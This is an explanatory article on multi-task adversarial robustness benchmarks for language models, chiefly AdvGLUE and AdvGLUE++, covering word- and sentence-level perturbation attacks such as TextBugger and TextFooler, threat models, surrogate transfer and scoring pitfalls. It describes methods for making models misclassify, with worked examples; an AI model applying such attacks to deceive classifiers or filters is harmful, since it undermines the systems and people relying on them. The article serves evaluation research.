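# Multi-task adversarial robustness benchmarks for language models, and whether their attacks resemble real ones

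## What these benchmarks measure

A multi-task adversarial robustness benchmark tests how well a language model performs when someone alters its input to make it fail. The tester runs the model on several tasks, such as judging the tone of a film review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then on altered examples from those tasks, and reports how far its performance falls. Two such benchmarks are AdvGLUE (2021), which is built on five language tasks, and Brittlebench (2026), which adds typos and rewording to eight existing tests.

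Whether the resulting scores measure security depends on which alterations the test permits and on some arithmetic that is easy to get wrong, so this section begins with both.

### One changed word

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is chosen to make a model err but should leave the correct answer unchanged. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a very small example from an attack on a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier was built on BERT, an early language model. Changing "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" reversed the classifier's output, though no reader would think the reviewer's opinion had changed.

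An attack finds such a change by searching for it. Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct answer, $f$ for the model and $\delta$ for the change. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, state the search in its standard form:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}[f(x+\delta);\, y]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of changes that the rules permit. The attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. A typical attack tries candidates, such as typos and synonyms, keeps whatever raises the loss, and stops when the model's answer flips or the candidates run out. Trying every candidate is usually impractical, so the search returns the worst change it found. The true worst case may be worse, so a model's measured robustness is an upper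 limit on its real robustness under those rules.

The formula compares the model's answer on the altered text with $y$, the correct answer to the original text. This comparison is fair only if the alteration preserves the label, meaning that people still give the altered text its original correct answer. The formula doesn't guarantee this. If an attacker changes "Skip" to "See" in the review above, a model that switches to "positive" is right, but the attack still counts as a success. To rule out such cases, the benchmark's builders have to write label preservation into $\mathcal{C}$ or have people check the results afterwards.

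Most attacks are designed to preserve meaning, which usually preserves the correct label too. Morris and colleagues imagine an exception in which a program classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English, so replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) bases its requirement on the task instead, accepting a change if the expected answer stays the same and the information needed to reach it is still there.

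### What counts as a small change

Researchers who attack image classifiers conventionally define $\mathcal{C}$ by capping how much each pixel's value may change, which is possible because an image is a grid of numbers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls this a common but highly limited choice. The cap matches human eyesight poorly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) points out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change by this measure. Still, two laboratories that use the same cap are running the same test.

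Text has no counterpart to an imperceptible change, because two different strings can always be told apart, and a single letter can reverse a sentence ("now" for "not"). TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page from the documentation of an open-source attack library, describes two substitutes for imperceptibility. They are visual similarity, where only a few characters differ, and semantic similarity, where the new text is a paraphrase. Asking people to judge every candidate would cost too much. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that attacks instead rely on proxies, such as the number of words changed or an automatic estimate of how far the meaning has moved.

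Morris and colleagues divide the possible restrictions on an attack into four types and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" breaks the restriction on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. Scattering digits and symbols through the words breaks the one on overlap, which limits how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and grammar but breaks the fourth restriction, that the text must not look tampered with. Which restrictions matter depends on the attacker. A plagiarist trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs clean grammar, whereas people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered it and don't care.

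The choice of restrictions can affect the result more than anything else. Morris and colleagues took TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, and asked people whether its changes preserved meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings for three sets of reviews ranged from 3.05 to 3.41, or roughly "not sure". They then required closer synonyms and more similar sentences, until the judges on average more or less agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. With the same search procedure, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews and from 95.1% to 14.8% on a sentence-inference task.

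The same looseness had also distorted a comparison between attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, an older method. But under identical restrictions GeneticAttack succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with loose rules and 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones. BERT is long superseded, so these percentages don't describe current models, but their dependence on the rules is not due to BERT's age.

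### Several tasks, one average

A suite covers several tasks because a model that is weak on one may not be weak on another, and because a change that preserves the correct answer in one task can alter it in another. In *Adversarial GLUE*, the paper that introduced AdvGLUE, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) appended irrelevant material to items in four of their five tasks. They left out the fifth, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, because the added material might change the correct answer.

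The benchmark combines its five task scores into a macro-average, which gives each task equal weight however many items it holds. DeBERTa, the best of the models tested, scored 57.9, 55.4, 79.0, 57.9 and 54.2 on the altered tasks, for an average of 60.9. The 79.0 comes from the smallest task, which has 304 items. The largest has 1,864, so an item in the smallest task carries about six times the weight of an item in the largest. Without the smallest task, the average would be 56.3. Equal weighting is legitimate, since pooling all the items would let the largest task dominate, but a gap of a few points between two models may be due to one small task.

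### The threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Security researchers divide these elements slightly differently. Carlini and colleagues use goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what an attacker knows from what it can alter, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computing effort as a capability.

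Take a spammer facing an email filter.

- **Goal:** to have spam labelled as legitimate mail. The opposite error is of no use to the spammer, so a benchmark that counts every wrong answer as a success has a different goal in mind.
- **Knowledge:** anything from the filter's full internals, which researchers call a white-box setting, to nothing about how it works, a black-box setting.
- **Access:** what comes back when the spammer tries something. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that a query may return confidence scores or only a label. A spammer who learns only whether a message arrived has decision-only access, and searching under that condition takes many more attempts.
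- **Budget:** how many attempts, how much computing, and how much rewording before the advertisement stops selling anything.

Attacks with similar success rates can need very different numbers of queries. In the comparison above, under the loose rules, GeneticAttack's success rate was four points higher than TextFooler's, but it needed about 3,200 queries per review on average, compared with 77 for TextFooler. An attacker whose account gets blocked after a hundred tries would not benefit from the higher success rate.

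An attacker who can't query the target freely can develop the attack on a surrogate model and then use it against the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on. Carlini and colleagues report that adversarial inputs often transfer, even between models with different designs and training data. Benchmarks rely heavily on transfer because building the altered items once, on surrogates, takes far less work than attacking each new model separately. A high score can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that attacks developed on other models transfer to it badly. Zhu and colleagues raise this doubt about GPT-4, which they tested only with attacks developed on ChatGPT.

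Success rates measured under different threat models can't be compared directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about robots, where causing a task to fail and steering the robot to a chosen place are different risks. The point also applies to text with little change.

### Three things a suite may imitate

Ordinary user error involves no attacker. People mistype, leave out spaces and phrase questions oddly, so the natural thing to measure is the average harm done by the mistakes they actually make. Brittlebench studies this kind of error; Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, by roughly 2%. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that occur without an adversary.

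A worst case found by search is a different quantity, a maximum. Carlini and colleagues give a good reason to measure it even when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a directed search may find it. Wang and colleagues describe AdvGLUE's setting as "approximately worst-case".

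Attackers with something to gain aren't limited to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automatic copyright detector. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and the audience puts up with it. Spammers often write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to perturb. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

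Benchmark suites do not always separate ordinary user errors from errors chosen to do damage. Zhu and colleagues say they aim to simulate ordinary users' slips, but they generate typos and synonyms with attack algorithms that search for damaging ones. Users don't choose the misspellings that do the most harm, so performance drops measured this way probably overstate the effect of everyday carelessness.

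Carlini and colleagues partly defend using worst-case tests to stand in for real attackers on images. They argue that a model that fails under the narrow pixel rules will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, although passing proves little. For text, this seems right only if the real attacker has at least the knowledge, access and budget that the test assumed. A failure that took the model's weights or thousands of queries to find is weaker evidence about a spammer who has neither. A pass is also weak evidence, because the spammer can use attacks outside $\mathcal{C}$.

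### The scores

Suppose two models each answer 100 items. Model A gets 90 of the original items right. After the attack, it gets 35 of those 90 wrong and 5 of the 10 it had missed right, which leaves 60 correct. Altering the text sometimes helps by accident. Model B starts with 70 correct, loses 16, gains 2 and ends with 56.

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | correct before ÷ all items | 90% | 70% |
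| Robust accuracy | correct after ÷ all items | 60% | 56% |
| Point drop | clean − robust | 30 points | 14 points |
| Relative drop | point drop ÷ clean | 33% | 20% |
| Attack success rate | turned wrong ÷ correct before | 39% | 23% |

A has higher robust accuracy, while B does better on the three scores that measure damage. A is the better choice to run under this particular attack because it still gets more answers right, but someone studying which model's answers the attack disturbs least would pick B. The damage scores make weak models look better than they are. In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "positive" to everything is useless, yet its relative drop and attack success rate are near zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that any evaluation should report clean accuracy, among other things.

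Relative drop, which PromptRobust calls performance drop rate, is meant to make results comparable across tasks. Zhu and colleagues score translation and reading comprehension by different measures from classification, so a ten-point drop does not mean the same thing on each. Relative drop is negative when the altered inputs improve performance.

For model A, the relative drop is 33% and the attack success rate is 39%, because the relative drop subtracts the 5 gains from the 35 losses and the success rate ignores the gains. The two measures are equal when the attack is run only on items the model first got right. TextAttack gives an example with 200 reviews, of which the model first gets 157 right. The software attacks only those 157 and succeeds on 128, for a success rate of 81.5% and a robust accuracy of 14.5% (29 of 200). The reviews the model first got wrong are not attacked, so there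 can be no gains. A suite that gives every model the same altered items also includes items the model first got wrong, so the two measures can differ.

Averaging over attacks can understate how often an attacker who tries several will succeed. If two attacks each break 20 of 100 items, and they break different items, the average is 20%, but an attacker who tries both breaks 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an item as safe only if no attack breaks it.

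In tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, attack success rate instead means the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, for example forwarding a private file to a stranger. It doesn't depend on whether the model originally gave a correct answer.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adjust

A static test set uses the same attacks on every model. An adaptive attacker looks at why an attempt failed against a particular system and designs the next one accordingly. Gilmer and colleagues frame the difference as a question of who moves first. If the attacker's procedure ignores the defender's model, it produces a fixed supply of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. An adaptive attacker moves after the defender and can keep changing the attack.

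## AdvGLUE: fourteen attacks on five language tasks

AdvGLUE is an altered version of GLUE, a set of nine English-language tests that was for some years the standard benchmark for language models. By 2021 GLUE scores were largely no longer useful for distinguishing good models. Bowman and Dahl (2021) observed in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that top scores approached or exceeded human performance on all nine tasks, although experts could still easily find faults in the high-scoring models. Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE by making five of the nine tasks harder. They left out CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, because no well-defined automatic attack existed for it, and WNLI because it had too little data.

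| Task | What the model decides | AdvGLUE test items |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 1,420 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing | 422 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 1,864 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 968 |
| RTE | whether one sentence entails another, yes or no | 304 |

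That makes 4,978 items. Most began as ordinary items in GLUE's public development data. Wang and colleagues used all of that data for the two smaller sources (872 film-review sentences and 277 RTE pairs) and sampled 1,000 items from each of the larger ones.

AdvGLUE's adversarial items come from fourteen attacks. Five change individual words, five rework a sentence or add to it, and four are collections of items that people wrote or generated from templates they designed. CheckList and StressTest each count as two attacks because each supplied both distracting additions and complete hand-designed items.

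### Changing words

The five word-level attacks differ mainly in where their replacements come from. TextBugger misspells the words that most affect the model's answer. It can put a space inside a short word, delete a character, swap two characters, or replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or a lookalike, such as the digit 0 for the letter o.

TextFooler also starts with the important words but looks for synonyms. It represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways, and considers the 50 nearest words. A candidate must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, or 0.8 for film reviews, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. In one question about losing fat, TextFooler replaced "chest" with "torso".

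BERT-ATTACK hides a word and has BERT fill the gap, so that the replacement fits the context. But antonyms such as "funny" and "dull" can fit the same gap. Wang and colleagues therefore used synonym dictionaries to remove antonyms from the 48 candidates for each word. The results can still read oddly, as in a film review where "far less funny than the original" became "far smaller funny than the original".

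SememePSO takes substitute words from HowNet, a knowledge base that breaks word meanings down into basic units called sememes. It then searches for the best combination of substitutes with particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of candidate solutions (60 here) and moves them towards the best found so far. In one question, about which strangers have influenced your life the most, it replaced "influenced" with "infected".

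Wang and colleagues wrote the fifth attack, CompAttack, themselves. It combines typos, knowledge-based substitutes and context-based ones, and it needs access to the model's internals. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(e^*) = \lVert e^* \rVert_p + c \cdot g(x')$$

where $e^*$ is the change to the text's numerical representation, $\lVert e^* \rVert_p$ is the size of that change, $x'$ is the altered text and $g$ measures how far the attack still is from its goal. The constant $c$ sets how much damage is worth how much change.

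### Changing sentences, or writing new ones

Three of the sentence-level attacks change a sentence's structure. SCPN is a paraphrase generator that rewrites a sentence to fit one of ten common grammatical templates. T3, which also needs the model's internals, encodes the sentence as a tree and adjusts the numbers at the root, for up to 100 steps, to find a version that fools the model. AdvFever applies 23 fixed rewriting rules. These rules turned a reviewer's bet that a video game is more fun than the film into a sentence that begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film". AdvFever's success rate ranged from 0.3% to 6.6%, while T3's reached 97.7% on film reviews.

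The other two keep the original words and add distracting text. StressTest appends phrases such as "and true is true" to the second sentence of an entailment item. CheckList inserts random web links and account handles.

AdvGLUE also includes items that people designed. CheckList's templates test whether a model handles negation and the order of events, as in "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." StressTest's templates require reasoning about numbers. AdvSQuAD pairs a question with a sentence that merely resembles an answer, such as a question about the date of the Super Bowl with a sentence giving the date of the "Champ Bowl." *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes how paid annotators wrote ANLI's examples, trying to produce ones that a model would misclassify but another person would get right.

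These human-designed items don't derive from GLUE items, so there is no original version that the model first answered correctly. They therefore don't fit the idea of an adversarial perturbation well. A model that fails a StressTest item about how long Anne takes to clean a house may just be bad at arithmetic.

### One item's route into the benchmark

The automatic attacks need a model to run against, so Wang and colleagues trained three surrogates on GLUE: BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.

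One QNLI item pairs the question "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" with a sentence that ends "a huge influx as the entire population of the Dutch Republic amounted to ca.", cutting off before the figure. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, but when TextBugger changed "huge" to "hu ge", the surrogate model switched to predicting that it did.

The altered item then had to fool the other two surrogates, which it did. Wang and colleagues next discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Changing one word in a sixteen-word sentence alters about 6% of it, which is within the limit, but a single change in a six-word film review exceeds it. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the examples closest to their originals according to BERTScore, an automatic estimate of similarity in meaning.

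Finally, five annotators from Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk answered the altered item without seeing the original label. Each had qualified by answering at least 17 of 20 ordinary items correctly. The altered item passed if at least four of the five gave the original label, even if it had typos or bad grammar.

About 7 of every 100 successful TextBugger attacks on QNLI survived filtering. Of the rest, 59 failed to fool all three surrogates, 25 changed too many words, 7 split the annotators, and one or two led the annotators to agree on a different answer.

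Wang and colleagues turn this attrition into a measure of the attacks, the curated attack success rate:

$$\text{curated success rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers turned wrong by texts that survive curation}}{\text{answers correct before the attack}}$$

On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate falls from 95.38% to 8.97% after curation. No attack has a curated rate above 11% on any task. TextBugger has the highest curated rate on three of the five tasks, plausibly because people can understand a sentence with a typo more easily than one with a bad synonym.

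The fall in TextFooler's success looks much like the one Morris and colleagues produced by tightening its rules on meaning and grammar, but the main cause is different. On SST-2, 64 of every 100 successful TextFooler attacks dropped out because they didn't fool all three surrogates, whatever the quality of their English. An attack that fools only BERT counts as a failure under the curated rate, but it would be enough for someone attacking a product built on BERT. The low curated rates therefore don't show that attacks on a single known model rarely work.

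### Are 90% of the generated examples invalid?

The AdvGLUE abstract claims that around 90% of the examples the attacks generate either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators too, but the paper's own figures don't support this. Wang and colleagues break down the losses by stage for the five word-level attacks. The table gives their averages as percentages of successful attacks; the last column is calculated from the others.

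| Task | Failed to transfer | Too many words changed | Annotators split | Annotators chose another label | Survived | Rejected, among those people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 71% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 70% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 58% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 68% |

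Around 90% or more of the adversarial examples failed to reach the benchmark, but automatic filters removed most of them before any person saw them. Wang and colleagues put the share removed automatically at around 60–80% in their text, though the averages in their table are slightly higher, at 77–85%. An example rejected because it fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be good English with its meaning intact. Changing 20% of the words is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the meaning has changed.

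Annotators saw only about 15 to 23 of every 100 successful attacks, and they rejected between 50% and 70% of those. That rejection rate still reflects badly on the attacks, but it is below 90%.

Even the lower figure is hard to extend to all generated examples, because some of the rejections were not caused by the attacks. When Wang and colleagues tested their qualified annotators on unaltered items, the majority vote matched GLUE's label 95% of the time on SST-2 but only 85% on MNLI. So roughly one MNLI item in seven would have failed the label check without any alteration.

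The transfer filter may also have raised the share of invalid examples. If a substitution reverses the meaning of a review, all three surrogates are likely to change their answers, and each change counts as a successful attack. The word limit had the opposite effect, since it removed heavily altered examples that annotators would probably have rejected more often. Nobody measured the true share of invalid examples, which could easily be above half.

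### What the annotators let through

At least one of the examples that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate AdvGLUE seems to have the wrong label. In the original pair, from QQP, one question is whether you can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and the other is whether you can learn it at 24. The attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions are now about 24, so a model that labels them equivalent seems to be right, but the benchmark scores that answer as wrong. One example is little evidence of how common such errors are, but it shows that a label can be wrong even when four annotators agree on it.

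Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy on the curated items, which ranges from 85% to 92% depending on the task. They measured it by comparing one randomly chosen annotator's answer with the majority vote. An item was kept only if at least four of the five annotators agreed, so a randomly chosen annotator would match the majority at least 80% of the time on average. Human accuracy is therefore a weak baseline for judging models, because the selection rule almost guaranteed a high score.

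The distraction-based and human-designed items skipped this curation. Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition or relied on the crowdworkers who had checked them for earlier datasets. Assuming validity is reasonable for a distraction like "and true is true". But these items make up 35% of the test set (1,760 items), and the description of AdvGLUE as human-validated applies to them only indirectly.

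AdvGLUE sampled these extra items to give each attack similar weight, but the result is uneven, with 933 items from TextBugger and 57 from AdvSQuAD. The 1,262 altered test items for SST-2 also come from only about 785 original sentences, so that test is less informative than its size suggests.

### The results in 2021

The models that Wang and colleagues tested are now outdated. All were trained on GLUE's own training data, and none was a chat model. In the table, the MNLI score is the mean of the scores on two portions of the test set, and the QQP score is the mean of accuracy and F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses.

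| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 33.0 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 58.6 | 17.4 | 23.0 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 58.5 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 49.5 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 60.6 | 43.7 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 66.8 | 48.0 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 44.4 |
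| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 54.2 |

ELECTRA had the best GLUE average in this group but the second-worst AdvGLUE average. DeBERTa had the best AdvGLUE average, at 60.86. Training methods meant to make models more robust had mixed effects. One of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE average by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4.

ELECTRA's average of 41.69 is 8.5 points below RoBERTa's, and the whole deficit comes from the two entailment tasks, MNLI and RTE. It matches or beats RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, so a reader who sees only the average would wrongly take ELECTRA for a generally fragile model. On RTE, a yes-or-no task, ELECTRA scored 23%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Something pushed it consistently towards the wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what.

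Wang and colleagues also scored the models by type of attack and concluded that human-designed examples were the hardest. DeBERTa got 74.9% of the typo items right, 47.2% of the distraction items and 22.8% of the ANLI items. No model reached 30% on ANLI, where guessing among three options would give about 33%.

I would not — 

given how much the items differ — treat these figures as a ranking of attacks. The ANLI and StressTest items all belong to MNLI, which offers three answers, while the word-level scores average over five tasks, four of which offer only two. Nor were all the human-designed items hard. T5 scored 69.0% on CheckList's templates, better than on any automatic attack. AdvSQuAD's 57 items all have the same correct answer, "not answered", so a model that always said no would get full marks.

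### Items chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa

The transfer filter creates a more basic problem for comparing models. Suppose two models each fail on 200 of 1,000 altered items, and 50 of those failures are on the same items. The models are equally robust, but on a benchmark built from the 200 items that the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second 75%.

AdvGLUE's curated items were selected this way, with the surrogates, BERT and RoBERTa, as the first model. The surrogates would score zero on every item that passed the transfer filter, even though valid, transferable TextFooler attacks had overturned only about 9% of their correct answers on SST-2. Because the test leaves out the many attempts that failed against the surrogates, an AdvGLUE score does not estimate how often an attack succeeds.

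The BERT and RoBERTa models in the results were freshly trained with different random seeds from the surrogate copies used in filtering, so they don't score zero. BERT got 42% of the TextFooler items right and RoBERTa 57%. Some of the weaknesses the filter selected for were apparently specific to the surrogate copies.

Before AdvGLUE appeared, Bowman and Dahl had objected to building benchmarks from items that an existing model gets wrong. A new model can top the leaderboard on such a benchmark by making different errors rather than fewer, because the test leaves out the items that would expose its own errors. Wang and colleagues reply that their curation solves this problem, since items that fool several models reveal weaknesses that models share. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, which was trained on different data and still scored below RoBERTa.

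ELECTRA's result shows that the attacks can transfer to a model outside the surrogate families, but not that the ranking is fair. The result depends on the two entailment tasks, where ELECTRA scored strangely low. On the other three tasks, ELECTRA averages 56.0 and RoBERTa 53.5. Rebuilding the benchmark with other surrogates would properly test whether the ranking holds.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran something close to that test. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy items out of four existing datasets, then compared how the models ranked on the remaining items. The rankings changed with the choice of filtering model, especially when that model was strong. A model almost always fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and never rose. They saw signs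 of the same effect in ANLI, where RoBERTa did much worse than chance on the two rounds that annotators had written against it.

Phang and colleagues filtered unaltered items using one model at a time. AdvGLUE requires three surrogates to fail, which may soften the effect, and Phang and colleagues suggest combining diverse models for this reason. But two of the three surrogates are forms of RoBERTa and the third is a close relative, so the benchmark is probably biased against models built on BERT and RoBERTa. DeBERTa, ALBERT and T5 may have been more robust in 2021, but their lead over RoBERTa is probably overstated by an unknown amount.

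Some selection for failure seems likely among the distraction items too, though its extent is unclear. They officially skipped curation, but the best model got only 49% of them right, and a stray web link shouldn't ordinarily make a good classifier fail half the time.

The filter also removes attacks that matter to someone defending a particular system. Depending on the task, it discarded between 41% and 64% of successful word-level attacks because they worked on some surrogate models but not others. An attacker who can probe one target has no reason to discard an attack that works on it just because it fails on other models.

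### The test set after 2021

Wang and colleagues originally kept the test set hidden and released only a small development set, so developers had to submit their models for scoring. This limited later research. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used the development set, which has 78 items for QQP and 81 for RTE. With so few items, one answer changes the score by more than a percentage point.

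The leaderboard on AdvGLUE's website has no entry later than July 2022, when the best score was 65.45. In January 2024 the maintainers published the full test set with its annotations. Since then developers have been able to train on it, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web, so a high score from a newer model is harder to interpret.

Evaluators still use AdvGLUE. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) combine it with its successor, AdvGLUE++, in a single adversarial robustness score, on which Gemini 3 gets 77.2 and GPT-5 gets 71.6. They describe the modified texts as "altering semantic intent", although AdvGLUE used annotators to ensure that the changes preserved meaning.

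## AdvGLUE++: new attacks on the same tasks for chat models

AdvGLUE's automatic attacks were aimed at BERT and RoBERTa, which sort text into fixed categories. By 2023 attention had moved to chat models, which answer in free text. A chat model might therefore score high on AdvGLUE only because attacks designed for other models transferred poorly to it. In *DecodingTrust*, a broad study of the trustworthiness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran AdvGLUE and then built a new set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking chat models. Boxin Wang had also led the work on AdvGLUE.

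### Chat models on the old attacks

Wang and colleagues gave the March 2023 versions of both models a short description of each task and no worked examples. GPT-4 answered 78.2% of the altered items correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 67.4%. The best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard scored 65.8%, even though it beat GPT-4 on unaltered items by 92.7% to 87.6%. Its accuracy fell by 26.9 points, compared with 11.8 for GPT-3.5 and 9.4 for GPT-4. (The paper prints a drop of 8.97 for GPT-4, but that figure belongs to a different prompt. The two averages it gives differ by 9.43.)

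They concluded that GPT-4 appeared to be the most robust model on the leaderboard. On QQP, though, GPT-4 did slightly better on the altered items than on the originals. If an attack doesn't lower a model's score, the result is little evidence of how the model would handle an attack designed for it.

Attacks that reworked or padded whole sentences were the most effective against GPT-4, succeeding 31.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for word-level attacks. Still, replacing the single word "experienced" with "skilled" was enough to make GPT-4 reverse its judgement of one sentence's tone.

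One prompt told the models to ignore any typos, grammatical errors or synonyms that an adversary might have added. It barely changed GPT-4's robust accuracy and lowered GPT-3.5's to 64.1%. It also raised the share of GPT-3.5's replies that fell outside the permitted options from 2.1% to 9.8%. GPT-3.5 often replied that the sentence was jumbled or unclear, while GPT-4 tended to answer "neutral" when the only options were "positive" and "negative". Neither reply can match the correct label, although "neutral" may be a sensible reading of a garbled review.

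### Attacking Alpaca and Vicuna

A BERT-type classifier ends in a layer that produces one score per label, and the older attacks use those scores. For chat models, Wang and colleagues used the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer given the prompt. The attack searches for word changes that make $p(a \mid x')$, the probability of answer $a$ given the altered text $x'$, higher for a wrong answer than for the correct one.

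Wang and colleagues ran this search on three open models because it needs the probabilities. Alpaca-7B is Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, using examples that GPT-3.5 generated. Vicuna-13B is a larger LLaMA trained on chatbot conversations that users had shared online, and StableVicuna-13B is Vicuna after further training on human feedback. The researchers then gave the resulting texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Attacks found on Alpaca may have transferred better because it was trained on GPT-3.5's output, but the researchers didn't test this.

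AdvGLUE++ takes its original items from the same GLUE development data as AdvGLUE. All five of its attacks are word-level, so it leaves out AdvGLUE's sentence-level attacks, which had worked best on GPT-4. Four of the five also appear in AdvGLUE (TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO). The fifth, SemAttack, combines typos with substitute words, much as AdvGLUE's CompAttack did.

| Model | Source of the altered items | Robust accuracy | Point drop | Unusable answers |
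|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE++, Alpaca | 55.6% | 32.0 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE++, Vicuna | 59.0% | 28.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | AdvGLUE++, StableVicuna | 63.3% | 24.3 | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE | 67.4% | 11.8 | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE++, Alpaca | 49.2% | 29.9 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE++, Vicuna | 50.4% | 28.7 | 2.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | AdvGLUE++, StableVicuna | 59.7% | 19.4 | 1.7% |

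GPT-4's performance drops about three times as much on the new sets as on AdvGLUE. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 did well on AdvGLUE in large part because attacks built against BERT transferred poorly to it. These models are long superseded, but the size of the change suggests that scores from transferred attacks may overstate robustness.

### How much depends on the surrogate

GPT-4's results on each task show that some of the three surrogates produced harder items than others. Wang and colleagues report the two portions of MNLI separately.

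| Items given to GPT-4 | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI, first portion | MNLI, second portion | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.4 | 91.9 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| AdvGLUE | 69.9 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 80.2 | 88.8 |
| AdvGLUE++, Alpaca | 77.2 | 23.1 | 65.7 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 48.6 |
| AdvGLUE++, Vicuna | 84.6 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 31.5 | 76.4 | 45.3 |
| AdvGLUE++, StableVicuna | 78.6 | 51.0 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 51.8 |

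On QQP, GPT-4 scores 23% on the items developed on Alpaca and 69% on those developed on Vicuna, though the same five attack methods were used for both. Scores also differ between items developed on Vicuna and those developed on StableVicuna, which is Vicuna with further training. On the second portion of MNLI, GPT-4 scores 31% on one of these sets and 62% on the other. On film reviews, all three new sets were easier than AdvGLUE for both GPT models. One likely reason is that AdvGLUE kept automatic attacks only if they had fooled three models.

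Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversarial texts developed on Alpaca transfer best. Robust accuracy supports this, but their results by attack method contradict it. Averaged over methods and tasks, the attacks developed on Vicuna succeed against GPT-4 46.8% of the time and those developed on Alpaca 40.5%. The two measures probably rank the two sources differently because some methods produced far more texts than others.

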